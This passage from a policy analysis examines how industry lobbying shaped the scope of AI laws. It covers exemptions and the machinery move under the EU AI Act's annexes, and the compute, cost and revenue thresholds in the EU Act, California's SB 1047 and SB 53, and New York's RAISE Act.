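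The two deleted items were the list of countries where the provider sells the system and a short summary of the grounds for concluding that it is not high-risk. A researcher will still be able to see that the provider of a CV tool relied on the "preparatory work" condition, but not why it thought the condition applied. National authorities can ask for the full reasoning. The change does not exempt any more systems, but it makes wrongful exemptions harder for outsiders to spot.

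### Entries that Parliament tried to add

Parliament's two lead negotiators also proposed a longer list of uses. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence Tudorache Benifei report extends list of systems* describes their report, which would have added systems that political parties use to influence voters, systems intended for children, and systems that can write informative or scientific articles. Only the entry about voters reached the final Act. Lawmakers dealt with text generation partly through transparency duties and the separate rules for general-purpose models, which were more contested.

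In June 2023 Parliament also voted to list the recommender systems of very large social media platforms, meaning the software that chooses which posts each user sees. This entry would have applied to a few of the world's richest technology companies. Parliament and the Council dropped it from the final Annex III during their negotiations.

Olson's theory predicts that such a small group would fight hard and probably win, and the outcome fits. But negotiators may also have thought a second set of duties unnecessary, because another EU law, the Digital Services Act, already requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks from their recommender systems. The 2026 omnibus still treats risk assessments and audits under that law as the starting point for checking AI built into these platforms. The public record does not show whether lobbying or this overlap mattered more.

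The elections entry survived, along with the exclusion for campaign logistics that Parliament had written into the same amendment, as eucrim's *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act* shows. The elections entry did not affect any established industry as directly as the recommender entry affected social media companies.

Lawmakers are more willing to lengthen a list after a scandal, so companies' opponents may have to wait for one, whereas companies can ask for exemptions in any year. The omnibus added AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material to the AI Act's banned practices. Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) links this to sexual images generated by Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Similarly, formamide joined the chemical list after the alarm over children's puzzle mats.

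### A delay that exempts some systems for good

Businesses had complained about red tape, but lawmakers also had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk duties, because the technical standards explaining how to meet them were late. According to the European Parliament's research service, Europe's standards bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, only in October 2026.

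Providers could have complied without the standards, but they would have been less sure whether they were doing enough. Some delay was therefore reasonable, and it is hard to say how much of the delay was due to lobbying.

The delay also gives manufacturers more time to qualify for an exemption. Under the AI Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. The omnibus confirms that this exemption applies to a whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical ones afterwards without meeting the new requirements.

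Under the original timetable, a hiring tool that first goes on sale in November 2027 would have been subject to the high-risk duties from its first day. It is now exempt until its provider makes a significant change to its design. Many systems will lose the exemption fairly quickly because AI products change often, but providers will have a reason to describe their updates as minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

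### How machinery left Section A

The Commission's omnibus proposal did not move any product law between the two sections of Annex I. Parliament introduced that idea in the negotiating position it adopted in March 2026, proposing to delete Section A and move all its laws to Section B, where the duties apply only through each product's own law.

An internal note of 17 April from the Council of the EU records "no support" among governments for such a radical change. According to the note, medical devices, toys, lifts, machinery and other products would be largely exempt from the high-risk rules for the foreseeable future. But negotiators in the Cypriot-led talks needed an agreement before August, when the original duties for listed uses would have started.

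The note therefore proposed a package of smaller concessions, including a new definition of "safety component" intended "to clearly reduce the number of AI systems that are regulated as high-risk". It then set out four options in case Parliament wanted more. Only the last involved moving any product law to Section B, and its example was machinery.

The two sides failed to agree in late April, a delay that Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* attributes to Annex I. On 7 May they reached a deal that moved only machinery. The European Parliament gave final approval in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* quotes the brief official reason for the move, a recital that refers to "the specific nature of machinery" and the need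 for simpler rules.

### What the documents show about industry's influence

Reuters reported that lawmakers excluded machinery after calls from businesses such as Siemens, the German engineering group, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE claimed credit. Its *AI omnibus* (2026) says the exclusion was a key proposal in a letter that DIGITALEUROPE organised and more than 50 associations signed. "This is what happens when legislators listen to industry," its director general said. Trade associations want to impress their members, so such statements may overstate their influence.

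A paper in the German parliament's lobby register is more informative because it contains specific requests. VDMA, the German machinery association, wrote it in response to the Council's package, before the final deal. The table compares VDMA's requests with the text that lawmakers agreed on.

| VDMA's request | Agreed text |
|---|---|
| Move at least the Machinery Regulation to Section B | Granted |
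| If the Commission gets a power to remove overlaps, make it use delegated acts instead of implementing acts | Granted |
| Switch off AI Act requirements automatically where a more specific product law covers the same risks | Refused; the Commission must first identify the cases |
| Exclude components that a product needs in order to function from "safety component" | Refused |
| Accept other recognised methods besides official standards as a way to avoid outside assessment | Refused |
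| Add no wording about changes to the essential health and safety requirements | Refused; the Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation |

VDMA got its main request but lost most of its technical ones. Its two successes do not prove that its paper changed anyone's mind, because Parliament already wanted to move machinery and had its own reason to prefer delegated acts, which it can veto. The paper does show that VDMA had decided what it would settle for, and that this matched the last of the Council's four options.

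The German government's role is less clear. The Council's note attributes some of the ideas in it to "some delegations" without naming them. Germany would be an obvious candidate because it is home to Siemens and VDMA, but this is inferred from its interests rather than from evidence of what it did.

### Double assessment and the €600,000 figure

Manufacturers argued that they would have to prove the safety of the same machine twice, once under the AI Act and once under machinery law. DIGITALEUROPE says the move saves a typical small or medium-sized firm up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. It bases the figure on a 2025 report by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, which is linked to a venture capital firm. Both organisations have an interest in lighter rules, and the figure is a maximum, not an estimate of what most firms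 would pay.

The term "double assessment" is also somewhat misleading. For products in Section A, the AI Act adds its requirements to the assessment already required by the product's own law, so one procedure covers both sets of requirements. The Act also lets manufacturers combine the risk management and quality systems that the two laws require. Manufacturers would still have extra work, especially while most of the standards were missing, and some of it would probably overlap.

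The saving may not last either. The Commission has to put equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and if it does this faithfully, much of the cost will come back under that regulation. A large permanent saving would suggest that the replacement rules were weaker.

### The unions' reply

industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, called the deal "a dangerous turning point". It argued that Section A applies the AI Act's strictest duties automatically, whereas Section B would leave workers with weaker and more fragmented protection. The European Trade Union Confederation made a similar case in Social Europe. It described a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a person, and which keeps no record that would explain the failure.

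The confederation says that the move to Section B leaves machinery in limbo until August 2028. The gap is real, but it exists because the omnibus postponed the duties for all Annex I products to 2 August 2028. The replacement rules for machinery must apply by the same date, so if the Commission is on time, the gap will be no longer for machinery than for toys or lifts.

If the Commission is late, the duties for lifts still start on the set date, but no duties start for machinery until the Commission has adopted the replacement rules. The unions have some reason to worry, because the Commission missed its deadline for the classification guidelines by more than three months.

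They also fear that the replacement will be weaker. The omnibus instructs the Commission to reflect the AI Act's main technical requirements, along with its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The instruction omits Article 26, which sets duties for organisations that use high-risk systems, including a duty on employers to inform workers before using such a system in the workplace. Machinery law is mostly about manufacturers, so this duty could disappear even if the Commission follows the instruction in full.

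The unions' case is weaker on two points. The Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, already contains some rules for AI, including one that requires certain self-learning safety systems to keep data on their decisions for a year. The new definition of "safety component" should also cover the forklift's brake. The European Parliament and Council exclude systems that serve only purposes such as convenience or performance, but they include systems that are intended to prevent injuries or whose failure would endanger people.

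In Osborne Clarke's example, software that times a lift's doors may be a safety component even if its purpose is efficiency, because a malfunction could injure someone. A connected toy's music recommendations are unlikely to qualify. The Council wanted the definition to reduce the number of high-risk systems. It may do so slightly, but lawmakers kept a safeguard for the most dangerous cases.

### Did the machinery list shrink from 25 categories to six?

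industriAll Europe also claims that industry lobbying had already weakened the Machinery Regulation in 2023, when the number of categories needing outside assessment fell from 25 to six. The claim matters for AI because a product's AI is high-risk under Annex I only if the product's own law requires such an assessment. Shortening a list in one law can therefore reduce the scope of another.

The Commission had proposed compulsory outside assessment for all 25 categories of machinery. The final law, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires it in every case for only six. Manufacturers in the other 19 categories can assess their own machines if they follow official standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise they too need an outside assessor.

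The 2023 machinery regulation is looser than the Commission's proposal but stricter than the law it replaces, which let manufacturers in every category avoid outside assessment if they fully followed official standards. The shorter list of six categories that require outside assessment still includes two for safety systems that use self-learning AI. These are narrower than the Commission's proposal, which covered all AI systems that perform safety functions.

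The Commission's draft guidelines would undo part of the effect on the AI Act. They count a product as subject to outside assessment if it faces "enhanced regulatory scrutiny", even when the manufacturer does the assessment but has to apply official standards. Osborne Clarke expects this to bring in substantially more products than a plain reading of the Act would. Officials can apparently widen a list through interpretation as well as narrow it, although companies may persuade them to drop this reading before the guidelines are final.

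### Why medical devices stayed

Medical device makers used much the same arguments as machinery makers and had many of the same allies. DIGITALEUROPE complained that device makers still faced overlapping duties, and that 95% of them were small or medium-sized firms. The association had asked for changes for both industries and won only the one for machinery, so the skill of its campaign cannot explain the difference in outcome.

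Most likely, governments were willing to give up one law and machinery was the easiest choice. Parliament had asked for all of Section A, and the Council needed a concession that would preserve the section. The Council had already named machinery in its own note, and VDMA had made clear that machinery was its minimum demand. Siemens and ASML could also argue publicly for the concession as national champions, which would be harder for a sector of mostly small firms.

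Moving medical devices would probably also have removed more from the high-risk tier, because most medical software that helps diagnose or treat patients needs an outside assessment under EU law, whereas most machines do not. The public can also easily imagine what might go wrong with a surgical robot, and the Commission uses robot-assisted surgery as one of its standard examples of high-risk AI.

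Organised opposition does not explain the result, because trade unions campaigned against the proposal to move machinery and lost. Stigler's work on veterinarians, however, suggests that such opponents can at least slow an industry down. The unions may have helped secure the deadline and the list of requirements that the replacement rules must reflect, but no document confirms this.

Olson's theory fits this case only moderately well. It predicted separate, narrow requests from each industry, but more than 50 associations signed one letter, and Parliament took up a demand that covered every product in Section A. The campaign still produced a narrow result, because governments could partly satisfy it by removing a single entry. A threshold would have been harder to divide among industries.

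Medical device makers could still have their AI Act duties reduced in two ways. First, the Commission proposed in December 2025 to deal with the overlap between the Act and medical device law in a separate reform of that law, which may be another reason why negotiators left the issue out of the omnibus. Second, the omnibus requires the Commission to decide by August 2027 where it can limit the Act's duties because a Section A law gives equivalent protection. Each industry in that section now has a reason to argue that its own law does.

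## Raising compute thresholds and adding conditions to them

Unlike the AI Act's lists, a compute threshold has no separate entries for lawmakers to remove. A company that wants to escape it has to persuade lawmakers to drop the threshold, raise it, or add a second condition that the company doesn't meet. In Europe, AI developers first opposed any threshold, and two governments later pushed for a higher one. In California and New York, the threshold stayed at 10^26 operations through the main versions of three bills, while lawmakers kept changing the conditions attached to it.

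### Google's case against measuring compute

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to put duties on the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. That autumn, its negotiators and the national governments discussed sorting the models into tiers, with the heaviest duties applying to "very capable" models and to general-purpose systems with very many users.

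In an October 2023 paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, Google argued that compute was unsuitable for judging risk. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable only if their design, training method and data stay the same, and developers keep improving all three. A threshold could therefore miss small but dangerous models, even if officials updated it regularly. Google cited LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that performed surprisingly well, and added that a developer can train a small model to copy a larger one's behaviour.

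Google also imagined two developers that use the same amount of compute. One checks its data carefully and keeps testing its model for safety, while the other does much less. A compute threshold would treat their models alike. Google rejected the number of users as a measure too, because a tool with a few users in a critical sector can do more harm than one that millions use for trivial tasks.

It preferred performance tests, which it compared to crash tests for cars. But it admitted that these tests were "still very nascent" and that a model's capabilities are not the same as its risk. Google wanted voluntary codes to settle the details, including which models the rules would cover.

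Google proposed dropping the compute threshold and waiting for tests that nobody had agreed on, which would have left the strict tier empty until the codes were ready. Even if small models can be dangerous, that isn't a reason to drop the threshold. Lawmakers could keep it and add a capability test, which would cover more models.

Google's first choice was to have no tier for models. It wanted the Act to regulate general-purpose AI only when someone used it in a high-risk application, which would have meant relying on the lists. This would suit a large developer, because if a small company builds a CV-ranking tool on Google's model and sells it, the small company is the provider of the high-risk system and has most of the duties. Firms can therefore lobby over which design lawmakers choose, as well as over its details.

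Google was likely to be above any threshold that lawmakers adopted, but abolishing the tier would have exempted it along with its rivals. In the worked example with six developers, no one loses from a change that exempts all of them, so the largest developers might not defend a rule even if it also binds their closest rivals.

### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and the 10^25 compromise

Two much smaller companies had the decisive influence, according to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024). One was Mistral, which was founded in April 2023 and had 22 employees. Just over two months later, its representatives had met the head of the Commission department for digital policy. Its main lobbyist was Cédric O, who had been France's secretary of state for digital affairs. In 2022, while still in government, he had called for more regulation of AI, even if that made Europe's rules different from America's. The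 following year he helped launch an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness.

Aleph Alpha, a German developer, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries in Germany between June and November 2023, including at least one with Chancellor Olaf Scholz. In lobbying papers obtained by the campaign group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications of AI rather than the models themselves. The German government adopted this argument. In October, French, German and Italian officials met industry representatives to discuss cooperation on AI. The following month the three governments circulated a joint paper that would have left foundation models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

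Parliament refused to give up binding rules, and the two sides compromised in December after 36 hours of talks. All developers of general-purpose models got some transparency duties, but only developers of models above a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP got stricter ones. Negotiators dropped most of Parliament's other proposals, such as checks on fundamental rights. Corporate Europe Observatory says GPT-4 was the only model above the threshold in early 2024, though the Commission's reference to a handful of companies suggests there may have been a few more.

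Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the final Act "perfectly manageable for us", and Aleph Alpha's founder said it was fine. Their satisfaction and access to ministers are well documented, but it is harder to show that they changed the governments' minds, because France and Germany had their own reasons to want successful national AI companies. The most direct evidence comes from Stanislas Polu, the founder of another French start-up, Dust. After a dinner with President Macron that Mistral also attended, he wrote that he had said something one week and seen "the highest instance of the state" make an announcement based on it the next.

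The American companies also lobbied heavily. Google's chief executive met three EU commissioners in one day. But the journalist Luca Bertuzzi found that many people involved in the negotiations had seen this pressure fade towards the end, because Mistral was doing the large companies' "dirty work". After Microsoft invested €15 million in Mistral in February 2024, Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been a front for Microsoft. The same behaviour could also be explained by a shared interest, since all these companies wanted the Act not to regulate models.

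The threshold ended that shared interest by putting OpenAI in the strict tier and leaving Mistral out. The three governments had to accept binding rules for models, and Parliament had to accept that most developers would not face the stricter ones. A numerical threshold made this bargain fairly easy because negotiators could set it between the companies they wanted to regulate and the ones they wanted to protect.

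### Requests to raise the European number

In January 2025 the French government sent the Commission its ideas for simplifying EU law. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025), in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges*, report that France wanted the Commission to update the threshold before the duties for developers began that August. The document did not specify a higher number. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, reports that by July both France and Germany were pushing for a higher one to reduce the burden on local companies.

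The French document also asked the EU to extend the Digital Markets Act, which restricts dominant technology companies, to the whole AI supply chain. France therefore sought lighter rules for developers such as Mistral and tighter ones for their largest foreign competitors.

The request came less than a year after Mistral called the Act manageable. This fits the prediction that developers just above a threshold or about to reach it will push to raise it. But a government made this request, and Mistral's part in it is unknown.

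Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has long warned about the risks of advanced AI, and other experts wanted a revision for different reasons. They supported a new threshold together with a way for developers to rebut their classification. They seem to have been concerned mainly that rapid progress in AI had made the existing threshold out of date. If a threshold meant for the most advanced models starts to catch ordinary ones, regulators may have less time for the models that worry them most. A higher threshold would therefore be weak evidence of successful lobbying, because companies and their critics both had reasons to want it.

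Germany's main industry federation, BDI, opened its paper on the Digital Omnibus with six groups of requests, none of which was about the compute threshold (BDI, 2026). The requests included postponing the high-risk duties to a fixed date and merging the two sections of Annex I. Olson's theory would predict this emphasis, since many of BDI's members sell products covered by Annex I and very few are likely to train models near 10^25 FLOP.

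The Commission can change the compute threshold by delegated act, and it preferred to keep the question out of its wider simplification of digital rules. It planned to brief national governments in September 2025. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. However, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

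The Digital Omnibus on AI amended Articles 50 and 56 of the Act but not Article 51, which contains the compute threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the subjects that its independent experts discussed in November 2026, including cyber risk and loss of control. The threshold was not among them. There is no sign that the Commission has since adopted a delegated act on it, so the threshold was apparently still 10^25 in early December.

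The exclusion machinery makers wanted became law about four months after Parliament called for it, although both Parliament and national governments had to agree to it. France, by contrast, had been asking for a new threshold for almost two years, and the Commission could have provided one without a new law. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because machinery was part of a package that governments urgently needed to pass, but a simple procedure for changing a threshold does not seem to make officials quick to use it.

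### How SB 1047 gained a cost condition

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 was California's first attempt at a law on frontier models and was much stricter than SB 53. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol before training a model and to be able to shut the model down, and it would have barred them from releasing the model if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties or similarly grave harm. The state Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1.

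At that stage, the bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, or if its developer expected it to be about as capable as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. The second condition was a kind of capability threshold. It would have covered a developer that used a better method to reach the same level with less compute.

In June 2024 Wiener removed the similar-capabilities route, which had been an alternative to the compute threshold, and added a cost condition. The bill would now cover a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million at average market prices.

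The cost condition would in effect have raised the compute threshold over time without a vote, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, had roughly estimated that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million, or $110 million on older chips, so the two conditions were about equally demanding in 2024. Suppose that 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million that year and the price halved every two years. By 2030, $100 million would buy 8 × 10^26 operations, and the bill would exempt every new model below that level.

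Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recognised this problem in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The bill would have let a new state body adjust the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million cost threshold. Staff noted that the legislature might have to act if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of this size proved dangerous.

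They nevertheless stressed the cost condition as evidence that the bill would not burden start-ups. The immediate loss of coverage was small, since the most advanced models of the time had used only about a tenth of 10^26 operations. One could also argue that the most expensive models will usually be the first to develop a dangerous capability, which would give lawmakers some warning before cheaper models catch up. This argument depends on lawmakers acting quickly on the warning.

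The bill had also exempted developers that could give reasonable assurance that their model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The committee proposed removing this exemption. Coverage would then have depended on compute and money, with no capability test that could bring a model in or take it out.

Another compute threshold determined who would be responsible for a modified model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations would take over the duties from the original developer. Committee staff doubted that this threshold was set at a sensible level. According to OpenAI, a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. GPT-4's original training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens. An outsider could therefore make a model much more dangerous while its original developer was still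 responsible for it.

After these changes, the main industry groups (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress) still opposed the bill in June. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it in September.

### The veto and the size of models

Newsom's veto message criticised the bill for covering only the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

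In a passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the governor still agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and he appointed the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53.

Newsom's complaint about size resembles Google's about compute. Newsom and Google both warned that a threshold could miss dangerous small models, and both preferred an outcome that would leave the large ones without binding rules for now. His other objection was in effect an argument for regulating by use, as Annex III does.

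Wiener's amendments had narrowed the bill to reassure people who feared for start-ups, and the governor then vetoed it partly because it was narrow. The deleted clause on similar capabilities would have partly answered the governor's concern, because it could have covered a highly efficient model, though it would not have covered a specialised model that was dangerous in one field but less capable overall.

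### The revenue condition in SB 53

In early July 2025, Wiener's next bill, SB 53, had a pure compute threshold. It applied to any developer that had trained, or started to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. On 16 July the Assembly's privacy committee considered amendments that added a second condition, at least $100 million in annual revenue, "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups". By September the revenue minimum was $500 million.

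The evidence of industry influence is unusually good here. The committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the higher revenue figure among changes that lawmakers made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended. The analysis does not identify who asked for which change, and warns that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

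The higher revenue figure did not help the largest companies in these associations. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, for instance, represents Google, Amazon and Meta, whose revenues are hundreds of times higher than $500 million. Other changes on the list helped such companies more. Lawmakers dropped the independent audits that would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and let developers keep their risk assessments for internal models out of public view. They also replaced the attorney general's power to update the definitions with annual recommendations to the legislature. As with the American banking bill, a package that included a concession to smaller firms also helped larger ones.

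Anthropic supported the bill. It might have done so because the rules would also bind its rivals, but it has long called for some regulation of frontier AI, so its support is weak evidence of either motive.

Three less obvious changes also reduced what the law covers:

- **Smaller models from covered developers.** In July the duties applied to a large developer's foundation models in general, though it could explain why it had excluded some as posing no material catastrophic risk. The final law applies only to models that themselves exceed 10^26 operations.
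- **Help with cyberattacks.** The July text counted a model's ability to "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack as a dangerous capability. The final definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so a model that helps a human hacker may fall outside it.
- **Stolen models.** Developers would originally have had to report any theft of a model's weights, the learned values that someone needs to run a copy. They now have to do so only if the theft leads to death or injury.

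The first of these changes may matter most. A company that trains a very large model often also sells smaller ones, which it may have trained on the large model's output. Under the July text, the company would have had to assess a small model trained this way or justify leaving it out. It now needs to do neither if the small model stays below 10^26.

Some changes strengthened the bill. Lawmakers lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries in the definition of catastrophic risk from more than 100 to more than 50. They also created the lighter set of duties for frontier developers below the revenue line. Under the July amendments, a developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties.

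The revenue condition also creates a delay, because it uses revenue from the preceding calendar year. A start-up that earns $50 million in 2026 and $900 million in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028, even if it released its most powerful model early in 2027. Growth that fast is plausible in AI. The lighter duties would apply to the start-up throughout. A large company cannot avoid the heavier duties by putting its models in a small subsidiary, because the law adds up the revenue of all affiliates.

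### New York exchanges one condition for another

New York's original RAISE Act also set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, but its other conditions were about spending. A model counted as a frontier model only if its compute cost more than $100 million or its developer made it by knowledge distillation, which means training a model on the output of a larger one. A developer had heavy duties if it had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total.

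Governor Hochul signed this version in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it. The amended law, as Cooley explains, replaced the spending condition for developers with California's revenue threshold of $500 million. It also removed the $100 million cost condition from the definition of a frontier model, along with the clause on distillation.

Removing the distillation clause narrowed the law. Distillation can pass on much of a large model's ability using a small fraction of the compute, so a distilled model may be far below the threshold of 10^26 operations. The original law could still cover such a model, much as SB 1047 could have covered an efficient model before it lost its clause on similar capabilities.

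Removing the cost condition, by contrast, extended coverage to models that exceed 10^26 operations but cost less than $100 million to train. There will be more of these models as computing gets cheaper.

The evidence of industry influence is weaker in New York than in California. Hochul's condition shows that lawmakers had to bargain to keep the law, but most of the amendments follow California's text, and she could have wanted that for consistency alone.

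### Two companies under seven versions of the law

Suppose that 10^26 operations cost $40 million at market prices. A start-up with $50 million in revenue has spent $120 million of investors' money to train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations. An established company with $2 billion in revenue has spent $80 million to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Neither model is distilled, and each company has only one model above 10^26. The table shows which duties each company would have under the main versions of the three bills.

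| Version | Conditions besides 10^26 operations | Start-up | Established company |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, as passed by the Senate | None; similar capabilities also count | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 1047, from June 2024 | Compute cost above $100 million | Full duties | None |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | None | Full duties | Full duties |
| SB 53, with the July committee amendments | Revenue above $100 million | None | Full duties |
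| SB 53, as enacted | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | Compute cost above $100 million | Full duties | None |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Lighter duties | Full duties |

"Full duties" means the strictest set of requirements in that version. These were much heavier in SB 1047 than in SB 53. Under the Senate's version of SB 1047, either company might also have used the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities.

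Both models exceed 10^26 operations in every row, yet each company is fully exempt in at least one version. The added conditions do not depend on what the model can do. A cost condition favours companies that train cheaply, and a revenue condition favours companies that have not yet sold much.

### The number survived, but scope did not always shrink

All three American bills ended with a compute threshold of 10^26, which President Biden had used in a 2023 executive order on AI, and the EU kept its threshold of 10^25. So far, lobbyists have not changed either number after lawmakers settled on it.

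The second half of the pattern, that new conditions reduce coverage, holds well for California. The June 2024 amendments to SB 1047 and the July 2025 amendments to SB 53 exempted developers that the earlier text had covered. The September amendments reduced the duties of companies with $100 million to $500 million in revenue and gave lighter duties to those with less. The main exception is New York, where the amendments helped the start-up in the table but extended coverage to the established company, so they could cover more of the large developers' models in the long run.

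American lobbyists may have left the 10^26 threshold alone because they had little to gain from raising it. When California first debated it, the threshold was about ten times the compute used to train any existing model. Europe's threshold was much closer to what European developers were building, and France and Germany asked for a higher one. Companies and the governments that support them are probably more likely to oppose a threshold when a particular firm is near it.

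Conditions also attract less attention than a change in the main number. A newspaper could accurately report, both before and after the amendments, that California regulates models above 10^26 operations. To work out what a revenue condition excludes, a reader would need to know the income of private companies, which often do not publish it. Compute costs are even harder to check, and SB 1047 let developers make their own reasonable estimate of them.

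### Sparing start-ups and having one standard

The main argument for a revenue condition is that compliance has fixed costs. If writing a safety framework and the required reports costs $2 million a year, this is 4% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 0.4% for one that earns $500 million. Heavy duties could therefore discourage new competitors and leave frontier AI to a few large companies. Companies can also calculate revenue easily, and accountants can check it.

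The argument is weaker for companies that can afford to train a frontier model. The same $2 million is less than 2% of what the start-up in the table spent on compute. Revenue can also understate a company's resources. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by spring 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 operations, it would have only the lighter duties.

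Concern for start-ups also explains the first revenue figure in SB 53 better than the second, since a company with $400 million in annual revenue could presumably pay for a safety framework. The lighter tier addresses that concern better, because it lowers costs for small developers but still requires them to report serious incidents.

A separate defence of New York's amendments is that developers should not have to follow two different sets of rules. Cooley expects companies to be able to use much the same compliance programme in both states. Legislators also had a reason to show that states could agree, because the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws.

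But New York achieved this mostly by adopting California's weaker terms. It dropped annual independent audits and the ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also removed its special protections for whistleblowers, although consistency didn't require this, since California has such protections. New York kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents and its higher penalties for repeat violations, and it added a requirement for large developers to file ownership details and pay towards the regulator's costs.

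Copying also spreads the effects of lobbying. California lawmakers chose $500 million as part of their response to opponents of SB 53, and New York adopted the same figure six months later. Companies that benefited from the concession in California therefore benefited in New York too, whether or not they had asked for it there.

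## What each design covers as the technology changes

A law's scope can change even if nobody edits the text. A compute threshold stays at the same number while developers spend more on training and find better methods. About 15 months of technical progress may put as much outside the law as raising the threshold tenfold would. A list of high-risk uses can also become outdated as companies invent products that match none of its entries.

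As training runs grow, more models exceed a fixed compute threshold, including ordinary ones that lawmakers never had in mind. Developers can also build more capable models without reaching the threshold as methods improve. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues argued that fixed thresholds can miss risky small models and overregulate harmless large ones.

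### How many models exceed 10^25 and 10^26

The research group Epoch AI publishes a list of models that it believes used at least 10^25 FLOP in training. The list runs to mid-2025 and contains 33 models, plus 22 that probably fall short. Only xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, have estimates above 10^26. Epoch AI labels the Claude Opus 4 figure speculative. Several other models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate.

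Most developers don't publish their training compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When it has neither, it infers compute from benchmark scores. It tested the benchmark method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, a Chinese model trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly put the model above the European threshold.

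Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large, an early flagship model from the French company Mistral, took 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations to train, based on its training cost and chip rental prices. If the true figure were 10% lower, the model would fall below the threshold, so outsiders cannot say with confidence whether it belonged in the strict tier.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) forecasts growth in the number of models above various thresholds. It starts with the likely compute of each year's largest training run, which had been growing by a factor of 4.6 annually. It then assumes that the training compute of other models, relative to the largest, will be distributed roughly as it has been since 2010. The table shows the results for models above 10^26 FLOP.

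| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive: investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

These figures count only notable models and treat all versions built on one training run as a single model, so a regulator that required a separate report for each version would have more reports to read. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use training compute thresholds will have to handle many models or raise the threshold over time.

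A threshold that covers many models is not necessarily a mistake. A model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2030 should be at least as capable as one trained with the same amount in 2025, so if the older model deserved scrutiny for what it could do, the newer one does too. Covering many models is mainly a problem if the law aims to single out the most advanced ones, or if the office checking them has too few staff to handle hundreds.

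### How better methods lower the compute a capability needs

Suppose a capability takes C operations to reach today, and better methods divide that amount by a factor g every year. After t years, a developer needs

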